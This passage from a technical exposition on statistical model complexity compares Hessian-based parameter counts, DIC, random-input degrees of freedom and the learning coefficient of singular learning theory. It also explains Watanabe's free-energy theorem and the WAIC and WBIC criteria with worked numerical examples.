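| 1 | 0.500 | 0.990 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.500 |
| Total | 2.41 | 3.49 |

The ranking of two models can also depend on $\alpha$. A model with eigenvalues 10, 10, 10 and 0 has a higher count than the model in the table at $\alpha=1$ (2.73 against 2.41) but a lower count at $\alpha=0.01$ (3.00 against 3.49). A prior that expresses a real belief about the parameters is part of the model and ought to matter, as a Bayesian would argue. But in deep learning, $\alpha$ is more often a tuned weight-decay setting or a constant chosen for the analysis.

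Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, revived the count for modern networks. They trained ResNet18, an image-classification network, at many widths on images from 100 classes. As the width grew, test loss fell, rose and fell again. Once the networks were wide enough to bring training loss near zero, the Hessian count followed the test loss, although it is computed from training data alone. The same held for convolutional networks of varying width and depth. They conclude that, of two models with the same training error, the one with the lower count is preferable.

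They also tested the uncounted directions in a small classifier with 2,181 parameters. Moving the parameters a distance of about 10 within the 500 flattest directions left every point's label unchanged. Moving them just 0.1 along the three steepest directions visibly shifted the decision boundary. So the Hessian does identify directions that matter to the function, at least near this solution.

These results are encouraging but don't establish a general rule. For ResNet18, Maddox and colleagues used only 100 eigenvalues, so the count cannot exceed 100 however large the network is. The count also cannot explain double descent in linear regression without a ridge penalty, the setting where double descent is best understood. Curth and colleagues point out that as $\alpha$ goes to zero, the count tends to the smaller of $n$ and the number of inputs. Past the point of exact fit, it therefore stays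 at $n$ while test error falls. A positive $\alpha$ doesn't help. Adding an input can never lower an eigenvalue of $XX^{\top}$, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $X^{\top}X$, so with $\alpha$ fixed the count can only stay level or rise. Maddox and colleagues report a linear example in which the count mirrors double descent, but the formula with a fixed $\alpha$ does not produce that pattern by itself.

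### The same function with a different count

Maddox and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling a ReLU network can change its Hessian count, and compare only models with the same parameterization. This restriction doesn't remove the problem, because rescaling can turn one parameter setting of a network into another setting of the same network.

Take one hidden unit, $f(x)=q\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$, with positive inputs whose squares sum to 0.1, and suppose it fits the data exactly. The Hessian of half the squared error is

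$$0.1\begin{pmatrix}w^2 & qw\\ qw & q^2\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0 and $0.1(w^2+q^2)$. At $w=q=1$ the nonzero eigenvalue is 0.2, and at $\alpha=1$ the count is 0.17. Now multiply $w$ by 10 and divide $q$ by 10. The function is exactly the same for every input, but the eigenvalue is now about 10 and the count is 0.91. In a network with a thousand such units acting on separate inputs, the total would go from 167 to 909 without any change in the network's behavior.

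Weight decay partly solves this problem. For a fixed product $qw$, the penalty $w^2+q^2$ is smallest when the weights have equal magnitude, so training with enough weight decay selects the balanced version. Without it, gradient descent with small steps roughly preserves the difference $w^2-q^2$ from initialization, so the count may depend on how the network was initialized. This may be harmless when comparing networks initialized and trained in the same way, but it makes comparisons between training methods unreliable.

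Another option is to count the nonzero eigenvalues, whatever their size. Sun and Nielsen (2019), in *A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning*, show that a smooth, invertible change of parameters can change every entry of the Fisher information matrix but not its rank, which equals this count. The rank is 1 for both versions of the ReLU unit. In a trained network, however, many eigenvalues are tiny but not exactly zero. Someone has to decide which of them to count, and any cutoff based on size makes the count depend on scale again.

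### A flat direction that the data still constrain

Curvature can also be zero where the data are informative. If a model estimates a mean as $w^2$ and the true mean is zero, the expected loss near its minimum is a constant plus a multiple of $w^4$. The second derivative at $w=0$ is zero, so the Hessian count is $0/(0+\alpha)=0$ for every $\alpha$.

The posterior, however, is close to $e^{-nw^4}$ and narrows as data accumulate. With 10,000 observations, its standard deviation is about 0.06. If the prior had a standard deviation of 1, the data have removed more than 99% of its variance. MacKay's count is supposed to measure this fraction.

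The width of this posterior shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, while a regular parameter's shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$. The direction therefore adds $\frac14\log n$ to the free energy (its learning coefficient is 1/4). BIC would add $\frac12\log n$, and BIC with the Hessian count in place of $d$ would add nothing. Changing $\alpha$ or computing the eigenvalues more precisely won't help, because the second derivative contains no information about the fourth-order term.

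### The count in DIC

The deviance information criterion (DIC), a Bayesian relative of AIC, avoids the Hessian. The deviance of a parameter is minus twice its log-likelihood, $D(w)=2nL_n(w)$. As Zhou and Landsittel describe it, DIC's effective number of parameters is the average deviance over the posterior minus the deviance at the average parameter:

$$p_D=\mathbb{E}_{\text{post}}[D(w)]-D\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{post}}[w]\right).$$

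In a regular model with plenty of data, the posterior is a narrow Gaussian and $p_D$ is close to $d$. A network's posterior has several separate peaks, so averaging parameters that fit the data well may give a parameter that fits poorly.

DIC's effective parameter count can be negative even for the tanh unit $y=a\tanh(bx)+\varepsilon$. Flipping the signs of both $a$ and $b$ leaves the function unchanged, so with a prior symmetric about zero the posterior has two mirror-image peaks and its mean is $a=b=0$, where the network outputs zero for every input. Suppose the true values are $a=b=1$ and we have 100 observations with standard normal inputs. Apart from a shared constant, the average deviance over the posterior is about 100 and the deviance at the mean is about 139. DIC subtracts the second from the first, which gives a count of about −39 for a model with two parameters, and the count becomes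 more negative in proportion to the sample size $n$. Adding a negative count as a penalty improves the model's score instead of penalizing its complexity.

In practice one estimates $p_D$ by sampling from the posterior. If the sampler stayed near one of the two peaks, the estimate would be about 2, which would look sensible only because the sampler had missed the other peak.

### Degrees of freedom at new inputs

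Patil and colleagues note that classical degrees of freedom concern new labels at the training inputs, whereas users of a network care about new inputs. They define the optimism of a fitted model as its expected squared error on newly drawn inputs and labels, minus its expected training error. They then ask how many parameters a standard linear regression would need to have the same optimism.

The reference is least squares with $d$ normally distributed inputs and a truly linear relationship. Its optimism has an exact formula, which the last section used in halved form. Setting the two equal gives

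$$\frac{\text{optimism}}{\sigma^2}=\frac dn+\frac{d}{n-d-1},$$

and the solution $d$, which need not be a whole number, is the model's random-input degrees of freedom. It always lies between 0 and $n-1$.

Suppose two models fit 100 noisy labels exactly, and their expected squared errors on new data are $1.5\sigma^2$ and $4\sigma^2$. Both have 100 classical degrees of freedom. Their random-input degrees of freedom are about 50 and 76, so this count distinguishes between interpolating models. No interpolating model can have fewer than about 38 random-input degrees of freedom here, because its training error is zero and its expected error on new data is at least $\sigma^2$.

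Patil and colleagues separate two sources of optimism by training the same procedure on pure noise as well as on the real labels. They call the degrees of freedom measured on noise intrinsic and those measured on the real labels emergent. For minimum-norm linear regression, which picks the interpolating solution with the smallest coefficients, they prove under standard large-sample assumptions that the intrinsic figure rises until the number of inputs equals $n$ and then falls. In their random forests, once a single tree had interpolated the data, averaging more trees also lowered both figures, even though the number of leaves kept growing.

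The method is limited by the inputs it needs. Estimating the optimism requires an estimate of the error on new data, typically from cross-validation, which repeatedly retrains the model with part of the data left out and tests it on that part. But that error estimate is already enough to choose a model for prediction. The method also needs the noise variance, and Patil and colleagues suggest using the error of the best available model in its place. If that model interpolates, its optimism divided by this substitute is exactly 1, so it gets about $0.38n$ degrees of freedom however well it predicts. The intrinsic version requires another round of training on artificial noise.

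Fewer degrees of freedom also do not always mean better predictions. On linear data with 200 observations and 100 inputs, the best ridge regression predicted better than the best nearest-neighbor method but had many more emergent degrees of freedom. On data designed to favor random forests, the random forest predicted best and had the most emergent degrees of freedom of the three methods. The theory so far covers regression with squared error, and Patil and colleagues leave classification to future work.

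### Scores that need no new labels

Curth and colleagues count effective parameters without test labels. For a method that predicts with weights $s(x)$ on the training labels, they average $n\|s(x)\|^2$ over new inputs. The result is $n$ if all the weight falls on one training example and 1 if it is spread evenly over all of them. When test error was plotted against this count, the double descent curves for trees, boosting and linear regression became the traditional U-shaped curve. Neural networks don't have explicit weights of this kind, so *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extends the count to them by approximating training as a series of simple updates. The accuracy of the count then depends on how accurate that approximation is.

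*Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models* (2025) is closer to the approach of Patil and colleagues. It uses random-input optimism itself as the complexity measure. It notes that this measure depends on the true signal and suggests comparison with white noise to obtain a version that does not.

The most developed successor does not count parameters. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) proves that all interpolating classifiers store the same amount of information about the noise in their training labels. They differ in how much of it affects predictions at new inputs. Nikolaou measures this by the entropy of the prediction at a new input across fresh training samples, which is zero if every sample leads to the same prediction. On an artificial task with 4,096 examples, a random forest and a fully grown decision tree both fitted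 the noisy labels. The forest had an entropy of 0.045 bits and an error rate 0.005 above the best possible, while the tree had 0.660 bits and 0.131.

Nikolaou used this to select models, training each candidate on two separate halves of the data and choosing the one whose two versions gave the most similar predictions on unlabeled inputs. Across 15 real data sets with label noise, this method's regret (how much worse its choice was than the best candidate) was 60% lower than that of ordinary validation on held-out labels. It matched five-fold cross-validation with a quarter of the computation. The candidates must be flexible enough to fit the data, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer would also show no variation. The method can also fail when the label noise is lopsided. Because it scores a training procedure, it cannot be used to choose the better of two finished networks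 from the same procedure.

### What the counts are still good for

Label-sensitivity degrees of freedom remain a sound correction to training error for new labels at the same inputs, including in singular models, as long as the model doesn't interpolate and the refits are computationally feasible. Random-input degrees of freedom describe an already estimated prediction error well and put very different models on one scale, but they can't serve as a penalty that replaces the estimate. The Hessian count is a heuristic for comparing similar networks that were trained alike. DIC's count is unsafe for networks because averaging their parameters makes little sense.

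None of these counts repairs BIC. Even when the loss is exactly quadratic, the complexity term in the free energy is $\frac12\sum_i\log(1+\lambda_i/\alpha)$, which keeps growing with each eigenvalue after its contribution to the Hessian count has leveled off at 1. For the four eigenvalues in the table, lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.01 nearly triples this term, from 3.9 to 10.7, while the count rises by less than half. When the loss is not quadratic, as with $w^4$, the coefficient of $\log n$ depends on how quickly the volume of the low-loss region shrinks as the tolerance shrinks, and one has to measure that volume directly.

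## The learning coefficient, which takes the place of the parameter count

The learning coefficient, written λ, measures how fast the volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks as we tolerate less error. The correct formula for the free energy of a singular model uses λ where BIC uses half the number of parameters. The two are equal in regular models, but λ can be far smaller in a neural network.

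### How fast the near-optimal volume shrinks

Suppose that the model contains the true distribution, so that the divergence $K(w)$ is zero at the optimal parameters. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the prior probability of all parameters that are within $\varepsilon$ of optimal:

$$V(\varepsilon)=\int_{K(w)\le\varepsilon}\varphi(w)\,dw\;\approx\;c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right)^{m-1}\quad\text{for small }\varepsilon.$$

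The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold. The whole number $m$ is its multiplicity.

Three small examples show how this works. In each, the prior is uniform between −1 and 1 for every parameter.

- **$K=w^2$.** The condition $K\le\varepsilon$ means $|w|\le\sqrt\varepsilon$, which has prior probability $\varepsilon^{1/2}$. So λ = 1/2 and m = 1.
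- **$K=w^4$.** Now $|w|$ can be as large as $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1.
- **$K=a^2b^2$.** The near-optimal region is a thickened cross around the two axes. For each $a$, the other parameter can be as large as $\sqrt\varepsilon/|a|$, and adding up over $a$ gives a probability of $\sqrt\varepsilon\,(1+\frac12\log\frac1\varepsilon)$. So λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

The table adds an ordinary two-parameter bowl for comparison.

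| Loss | V at ε = 0.0001 | V at ε = 0.00000001 | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^2+b^2$ | 0.000079 | 0.0000000079 | 1 | 1 |
| $w^2$ | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1/2 | 1 |
| $a^2b^2$ | 0.056 | 0.0010 | 1/2 | 2 |
| $w^4$ | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1/4 | 1 |

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, interpret λ as approximately the number of extra bits of precision the parameters need to halve an already small error. A regular parameter needs half a bit, and the parameter in $w^4$ needs a quarter.

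Murfet and colleagues point out that in the simple case where $K$ is quadratic in $d'$ directions and constant in the others, $\lambda=d'/2$. The steepness of the quadratic directions doesn't affect λ. For example, replacing $w^2$ with $100w^2$ divides $V$ by 10 at every small tolerance, which adds 2.3 to the free energy at any sample size but leaves λ at 1/2.

The learning coefficient λ avoids the rescaling problem of the Hessian count. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of parameters leaves λ unchanged, so the two versions of the rescaled ReLU unit in the last section have the same λ. They also define a local learning coefficient, which uses only the volume near one parameter setting. The λ of the whole model is the smallest local learning coefficient among its optimal parameters.

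### Watanabe's free-energy theorem

The link between volume and free energy is a short calculation. For any $K$ that is never negative,

$$\int e^{-nK(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw=\int_0^\infty n\,e^{-n\varepsilon}\,V(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon.$$

The factor $e^{-n\varepsilon}$ removes almost all contributions from tolerances above a few times $1/n$. Substituting the formula for $V$ gives a constant times $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$, whose negative logarithm is $\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n$ plus a constant.

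That calculation uses the expected loss, while the free energy depends on the training loss, which varies from sample to sample. Watanabe's theorem, as stated in Watanabe's WBIC paper, is that this variation affects only a bounded remainder:

$$F_n=nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+R_n.$$

Here $w_0$ is an optimal parameter, and the distribution of $R_n$ converges to a fixed limit as $n$ grows. In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives BIC's penalty. If the model contains the truth and the prior is positive at the optimal parameters, λ is at most d/2.

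The theorem assumes independent observations from a single distribution, and it has four further conditions:

- The parameters lie in a closed and bounded set whose boundary analytic functions describe. (An analytic function is one that equals its Taylor series near each point.)
- The prior is an analytic function times a smooth, strictly positive one.
- The log-likelihood ratio $f(x,w)=\log\frac{p(x\mid w_0)}{p(x\mid w)}$ depends analytically on $w$. Tanh networks meet this condition, but ReLU has a kink and needs separate treatment.
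- Near the optimal parameters, the mean of $f$ is at least a fixed positive multiple of the mean of $f^2$. This keeps the noise in the loss small wherever the expected loss is close to optimal.

Free energy is the total loss from successive predictions, so its expected increase with one more observation is the generalization loss. The $\lambda\log n$ term increases by about $\lambda/n$, so Bayesian predictions have an expected loss about $\lambda/n$ above the entropy. This agrees with the $1/(2n)$ that Amari and colleagues found for a one-unit network.

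A single fitted parameter vector generally does worse. Murfet and colleagues note that maximum likelihood has an excess loss of $C/n$, where $C$ is usually larger than λ in singular models. For the tanh unit with nothing to fit, $C$ is about 0.75 (half the mean of the supremum calculated earlier), while λ is 0.5.

### How resolution of singularities yields the result

The volume near a complicated singularity is hard to calculate directly. Resolution of singularities replaces the parameters with new coordinates $u_1,\dots,u_d$ in which $K$ is a product of powers, $u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}$. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that every analytic function has such coordinates, although covering the region may take several overlapping patches. The change of coordinates stretches or compresses volume by a factor proportional to another product of powers, $|u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}|$.

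Each coordinate can then be treated separately. The volume in which $u_j^{2k_j}\le\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{(h_j+1)/(2k_j)}$. A product is small whenever any one factor is small enough, so the coordinate whose volume shrinks most slowly sets the exponent:

$$\lambda=\min_j\frac{h_j+1}{2k_j},$$

with the minimum taken over all patches. The multiplicity $m$ is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that tie for this minimum. In $a^2b^2$ both coordinates give 1/2, so m = 2.

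*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) illustrates the method with $(x^2+y^2)z^2$. Because $x^2+y^2$ is not a product of powers, we substitute $y=xs$, where $s$ is the slope of the line from the origin to $(x,y)$. The function becomes $x^2z^2(1+s^2)$, and the last factor is never zero. The substitution multiplies volume by $|x|$, so $x$ gives (1+1)/2 = 1, while $z$ gives (0+1)/2 = 1/2. λ is the smaller value, 1/2. A second patch, with $x=ys$, covers the steep lines and gives the same values. Larger problems need more substitutions. Watanabe's WBIC paper uses four patches for a small neural network with $K=(ab+c)^2+a^2b^4$ and finds λ = 3/4, where BIC would use 3/2.

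The new coordinates also show why randomness adds only a bounded remainder. Writing $u^k$ for $u_1^{k_1}\cdots u_d^{k_d}$, $n$ times the excess training loss becomes

$$n\,u^{2k}-\sqrt n\,u^{k}\,\xi_n(u),$$

where $\xi_n$ approaches a Gaussian process as $n$ grows. Both terms depend on $n$ mainly through $\sqrt n\,u^k$. Where the expected part is of order 1, the random part is too, and neither can change the coefficient of $\log n$.

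### The tanh unit at 10,000 observations

The unit $y=a\tanh(bx)+\varepsilon$ with a true output of zero has $K=\frac12a^2\,\mathbb{E}\tanh^2(bx)$, which is $a^2b^2$ times a function that is never zero. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) uses this to derive λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

At $n=10{,}000$, BIC's penalty on the free-energy scale is $\log n$, or 9.2 nats (units of natural logarithm). The correct leading terms, $\frac12\log n-\log\log n=4.6-2.2$, total about 2.4 nats. BIC therefore understates the marginal likelihood by a factor of $\sqrt n\log n$, roughly 900, up to a constant factor.

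This could change a conclusion. Suppose the alternative is a model with no hidden unit, which always predicts zero, and both models fit the data about equally well. BIC gives odds of 10,000 to 1 against the hidden unit, while the correct leading terms give about 11 to 1.

The constant terms matter at this sample size. For the plain loss $a^2b^2$ with the uniform prior used above, the exact integral gives a penalty of 3.0 nats instead of 2.4. BIC would then be off by a factor of about 500.

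### Trading loss against λ

The theorem also applies to separate regions of one model's parameter space. If the best parameter in a region has expected loss $L$ and local learning coefficient λ, the region's free energy is about $nL+\lambda\log n$, and the posterior puts more probability on regions where this is lower. In a regular model λ is the same in every region, but a neural network can have regions that fit slightly worse and have a much smaller λ.

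Suppose that region A has a loss 0.001 higher than region B and a λ that is 50 lower. The difference in free energy, A minus B, is

$$0.001\,n-50\log n.$$

At 100,000 observations this difference is about −476 nats, so the posterior is almost entirely in region A. The difference reaches zero at about 670,000 observations, and at a million it is +309 nats, in favor of B. On average, the odds go from 150 to 1 for A to 150 to 1 for B within only about 11,000 observations, although chance variation in the sample can move the point where this happens by tens of thousands of observations.

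The expected loss of Bayesian predictions from one region alone is about $L+\lambda/n$, so B predicts better once $50/n$ falls below 0.001, which happens after 50,000 observations. Between 50,000 and 670,000 observations, the posterior favors the region that predicts worse. The same lag occurred in the example of the line and the curve, but here it occurs within a single model.

### Models whose λ is known

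Calculating λ exactly requires a separate algebraic derivation for almost every model. Aoyagi and Watanabe found it in 2005 for reduced-rank regression, a linear regression whose inputs pass through a narrow hidden layer. Aoyagi later found it for deep linear networks, which multiply any number of weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them. Only the product of the matrices affects a linear network's output, so λ cannot exceed half the number of entries in that product. With 100 inputs and 100 outputs, the limit is 5,000 for any number of layers and hidden units.

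Factor analysis explains the correlations among $p$ observed variables by $k$ unobserved factors. Drton, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis*, prove that if the data really come from $r\le k$ factors, then for typical parameter values

$$\lambda=\frac{p(k+2)+r(p-k+1)}{4},\qquad m=1.$$

For a three-factor model of ten variables, the learning coefficient λ is 12.5, 14.5, 16.5 or 18.5 when the true number of factors is 0, 1, 2 or 3. BIC uses 18.5 in every case, so if the true number is one, its penalty at 1,000 observations is about 28 nats too high. Drton and colleagues also show that in the one-factor model λ is even smaller at some special parameter values.

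For tanh networks with one hidden layer, Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, gives the exact value when there is one input, one output and nothing to fit:

$$\lambda=\frac{H+s^2+s}{4s+2},\qquad s=\lfloor\sqrt H\rfloor,$$

where $H$ is the number of hidden units and $s$ is its square root rounded down. One hidden unit gives 1/2, as before. A hundred hidden units give 5, while half the parameter count is 100.

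*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives an upper bound on λ that explains why it grows so slowly. The bound comes from expanding the network's output in powers of its input weights. For tanh with one input, the powers are 1, 3, 5 and so on, and each gives one quantity that the data could determine. We count these quantities from the lowest power up until the powers add up to the number of input weights, though the number of output weights also limits the count. The bound on λ is half the count. With 100 hidden units, there are 100 input weights, and the first ten powers add up to 1 + 3 + … + 19 = 100, so the bound is 5. The bound matches the known exact values when there is one input, but can be too high when there are more.

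Watanabe considers a large network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, again with nothing to fit. If the input weights are fixed at random values and only the million output weights are trained, the model is regular and the coefficient of $1/n$ in the generalization error is 500,000. Training all two million weights lowers the coefficient. Watanabe gives an approximate upper bound of 13,737, but the approximation holds only for networks much wider than this one relative to their number of inputs. Kurumadani's rule gives a bound of 170,000 at this size, still well below the 500,000 with fixed input weights and the 1,000,000 that BIC would use.

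*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives the first algorithm that always finds the exact local λ for a two-parameter model whose $K$ behaves like a polynomial. The paper applies it to networks that reuse the same weights in every layer, and finds that λ can fall as layers are added. This happens, for instance, in a chain of $L$ linear layers that share one weight $w$. The chain's output is $w^Lx$, so if the true output is zero, $K$ is proportional to $w^{2L}$ and λ is $1/(2L)$.

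No exact method can compute the learning coefficient λ for a trained network of practical size, but sampling can estimate it. Exact values from small models help to check these estimates.

### The conditions that real data break

The theorem's fourth condition holds if the model contains the true distribution or is regular. Watanabe's WBIC paper notes that the condition can fail when neither is the case, as is usual for a neural network trained on real data.

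It fails, for example, when several different distributions in the model are equally close to the truth. Suppose the data are two-dimensional with true mean (0, 0) and variance 1 in each coordinate, and the model requires the mean to lie on the circle of radius 1 around that point. Every point on the circle has the same expected loss. But on a sample of 10,000, the difference between the log-likelihoods of two opposite points has a standard deviation of 200 nats, far more than any $\lambda\log n$ term for a model with one parameter.

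λ also depends on the unknown truth, as the factor analysis formula shows, and it can change suddenly when the truth changes slightly. For the weak tanh unit considered earlier, with $a=0.05$ and $b=1$, λ is 1 instead of 1/2. Yet at 1,000 observations the expected log-likelihood ratio between this truth and a true output of zero is only about 0.5 nats, so the free energy is nearly the same for both. λ describes what happens eventually for a fixed truth, which may not be relevant at the sample size at hand.

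The prior can also change λ. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, notes that λ is at least d/2 under Jeffreys' prior. This prior is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, so it is zero exactly at the singularities. In the tanh example, it raises λ from 1/2 to 1. According to *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022), variational methods, which replace the posterior with a simpler distribution, also change the coefficient of $\log n$ in singular models.

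Watanabe's theorem, like those behind AIC and BIC, assumes that the model stays fixed as $n$ grows, so it doesn't cover a network that has more parameters than training examples and grows with its data set. It also doesn't cover dependent data, such as successive words in a document. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues describe extending the theory to such data as an open problem.

### Gradient descent is not a posterior

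In practice, people train networks by gradient descent, which ends at a single parameter setting. Levine calls it a central open question whether gradient descent favors regions of small λ, as the posterior does.

Gradient descent without noise need not end where the posterior concentrates. The loss $a^2b^2$ is zero on both axes, and the posterior gradually concentrates near the origin, where they cross, as the number of observations grows. With 10,000 observations, the square within 0.1 of the origin in each direction has about 18% of the posterior, compared with 1% of the prior. But gradient descent with very small steps keeps $a^2-b^2$ constant, so a run that starts at (1, 0.5) ends at about (0.87, 0) on the horizontal axis. If a tiny amount of noise is added, the result depends on how long training lasts. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that letting the noise go to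 zero before the training time goes to infinity can lead to a different final state than taking the limits in the other order.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is noisy because it estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives conditions under which SGD approximately samples from a tempered posterior whose temperature rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size. One condition, that the covariance of the gradient noise varies slowly with the parameters, is doubtful near a singularity. At the crossing in the tanh example, every entry of the Fisher information matrix is zero, so the noise disappears.

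*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) gives the most direct mathematical evidence of a pull toward singular regions. It studies gradient descent with added noise of equal strength in every direction, when the noise is so weak compared with the gradient that the process can only move along the set of parameters with zero training loss. Larsson derives a candidate for the limiting motion, which drifts toward points with smaller λ, or with larger multiplicity if λ is equal. The pull grows without bound near those points. On $a^2b^2$, the process moves along an axis until it reaches the crossing, and then stays there.

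Larsson's result doesn't establish how networks train, because it doesn't prove that the actual process converges to the candidate, and it requires an analytic loss and equal noise in all directions. SGD's noise varies with direction. The result also concerns singularities of the training loss on a fixed data set, while Watanabe's theorem concerns those of the expected loss as the data set grows. Larsson leaves the connection between the two as an open problem.

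## WAIC, WBIC and sBIC, the criteria built for singular models

The learning coefficient λ gives the right penalty for a singular model, but it depends on the unknown true distribution. Watanabe devised two criteria that don't require knowing λ. The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) estimates generalization loss, as AIC does for regular models, and the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) estimates free energy, as BIC does. Both require samples from a posterior. The singular Bayesian information criterion (sBIC) also estimates free energy, but it uses maximum-likelihood fits and known values of λ instead of sampling.

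### WAIC adds a variance to the training loss

WAIC takes five steps:

1. Draw a few thousand parameter settings from the posterior.
2. Calculate the log-likelihood of every training example under every setting.
3. For each example, average the likelihoods over the settings and take minus the logarithm. The mean of these values is the Bayesian training loss.
4. For each example, calculate the variance of its log-likelihood over the settings. The sum of these variances is the functional variance, $V_n$.
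5. Add $V_n/n$ to the Bayesian training loss.

As a formula, with the expectation and variance taken over the posterior,

$$\mathrm{WAIC}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\mathbb{E}_w[p(X_i\mid w)]+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{Var}_w[\log p(X_i\mid w)].$$

In a regular model that contains the true distribution, $V_n$ is close to the number of parameters, so WAIC agrees with AIC. In the earlier example of a mean estimated with the wrong variance, $V_n$ is about 4, the same count as in the Takeuchi criterion, where computing it requires inverting a matrix.

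The variance comes from leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each example using a posterior based on all the others. Write $\ell_i$ for $\log p(X_i\mid w)$, which is random because $w$ is a draw from the posterior. Leaving out example $i$ amounts to dividing the posterior weight of each setting by $p(X_i\mid w)$. The loss on the left-out example is then $\log\mathbb{E}_w[e^{-\ell_i}]$, while its training loss is $-\log\mathbb{E}_w[e^{\ell_i}]$. Expanding both gives the difference:

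$$\log\mathbb{E}_w[e^{-\ell_i}]+\log\mathbb{E}_w[e^{\ell_i}]=\mathrm{Var}_w(\ell_i)+\text{fourth-order terms}.$$

*Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2010) proves that the leftover terms are only of order $1/n^2$ in both singular and regular models. The proof requires nearly the same conditions as the free-energy theorem.

A second theorem in that paper limits how well WAIC can compare models with similar losses. It considers the generalization loss minus the best parameter's loss on new data, and the cross-validation loss minus the best parameter's loss on the training data. These two differences add up to about $2\lambda/n$, which is not random. So the samples that give a model a better WAIC than average are the same ones from which it predicts worse than average. For example, if a regular model has one useless parameter,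 selection by WAIC keeps it in about 16% of samples, as selection by AIC does. In those samples the parameter raises the expected loss on new data by more than $1/n$, compared with an average of only $1/(2n)$ over all samples. This matters little when candidates differ in loss by much more than $1/n$.

### Why WBIC uses β = 1/log n

WBIC is the average of the total training loss over a tempered posterior:

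$$\mathrm{WBIC}=\mathbb{E}_w^{\beta}[nL_n(w)],\qquad \beta=\frac1{\log n}.$$

WBIC requires one sampling run. At 10,000 observations, β is 0.11, so the data get about a ninth of their usual weight and the sampler moves further from the best fit.

To see why this average estimates the free energy, define $F(\beta)=-\log\int e^{-n\beta L_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw$. This is zero at $\beta=0$ and equals the free energy at $\beta=1$. Its derivative is the tempered average of the total training loss, so

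$$F_n=\int_0^1\mathbb{E}_w^{\beta}[nL_n(w)]\,d\beta.$$

The free energy is therefore the average height of a curve between β = 0 and β = 1. The curve falls as β rises, because a larger β concentrates the posterior on better fits. WBIC uses the one value of β at which the curve equals its average height.

The volume formula from the last section supplies it. Since the prior volume within ε of the best loss is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^\lambda$, the tempered posterior gives an excess loss of ε a density roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta\varepsilon}$. This is a gamma distribution with mean $\lambda/(n\beta)$, so

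$$\mathbb{E}_w^{\beta}[nL_n(w)]\approx nL_n(w_0)+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}.$$

The free energy is $nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\log n$ to leading order. The two expressions match when $1/\beta=\log n$, whatever the value of λ.

For the loss $a^2b^2$ at 10,000 observations, the exact penalty is 3.0 nats and BIC's is 9.2. WBIC's is 3.6 if we ignore sampling noise in the loss. Watanabe also proves that WBIC can have a random error that grows with $n$. If the model contains the true distribution, the leading term of this error has a standard deviation less than $\sqrt{\lambda\log n/2}$, and that standard deviation is zero for regular models and reduced-rank regression.

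### Estimating λ from two temperatures

Write $M(\beta)$ for the tempered average of the total training loss. The unknown $nL_n(w_0)$ cancels if we subtract $M$ at one value of β from $M$ at another, which gives the estimate

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{M(\beta_1)-M(\beta_2)}{1/\beta_1-1/\beta_2}.$$

Reweighting the samples from the first run gives the average at the other temperature, so a second run isn't necessary. The variance of the total loss under the same gamma distribution is $\lambda/\beta^2$, so multiplying the observed variance by $\beta^2$ also estimates λ, using only one temperature. At $\beta=1/\log n$, the error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\log n}$, so going from 500 observations to 5 million would reduce it by only about a third.

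Watanabe tested WBIC and the two-temperature estimate on reduced-rank regression with six inputs, six outputs and a true rank of 3. He used 100 data sets of 500 observations each and 250,000 sampling steps per fit. The table compares the estimates with the exact values of λ.

| Fitted rank | Half the parameter count | Exact λ | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 13.5 | 13.44 | 0.47 |
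| 4 | 24 | 15 | 14.69 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 30 | 16 | 15.74 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 36 | 17 | 16.53 | 0.88 |

The estimates are close, though slightly low for the larger models. WBIC chose rank 3 in all 100 data sets, but this was an easy test. Rank 2 scored about 3,000 nats worse than rank 3, and BIC's penalty increases by less than 40 nats per rank, so BIC would not have chosen too small a rank here either.

### WBIC on small data sets

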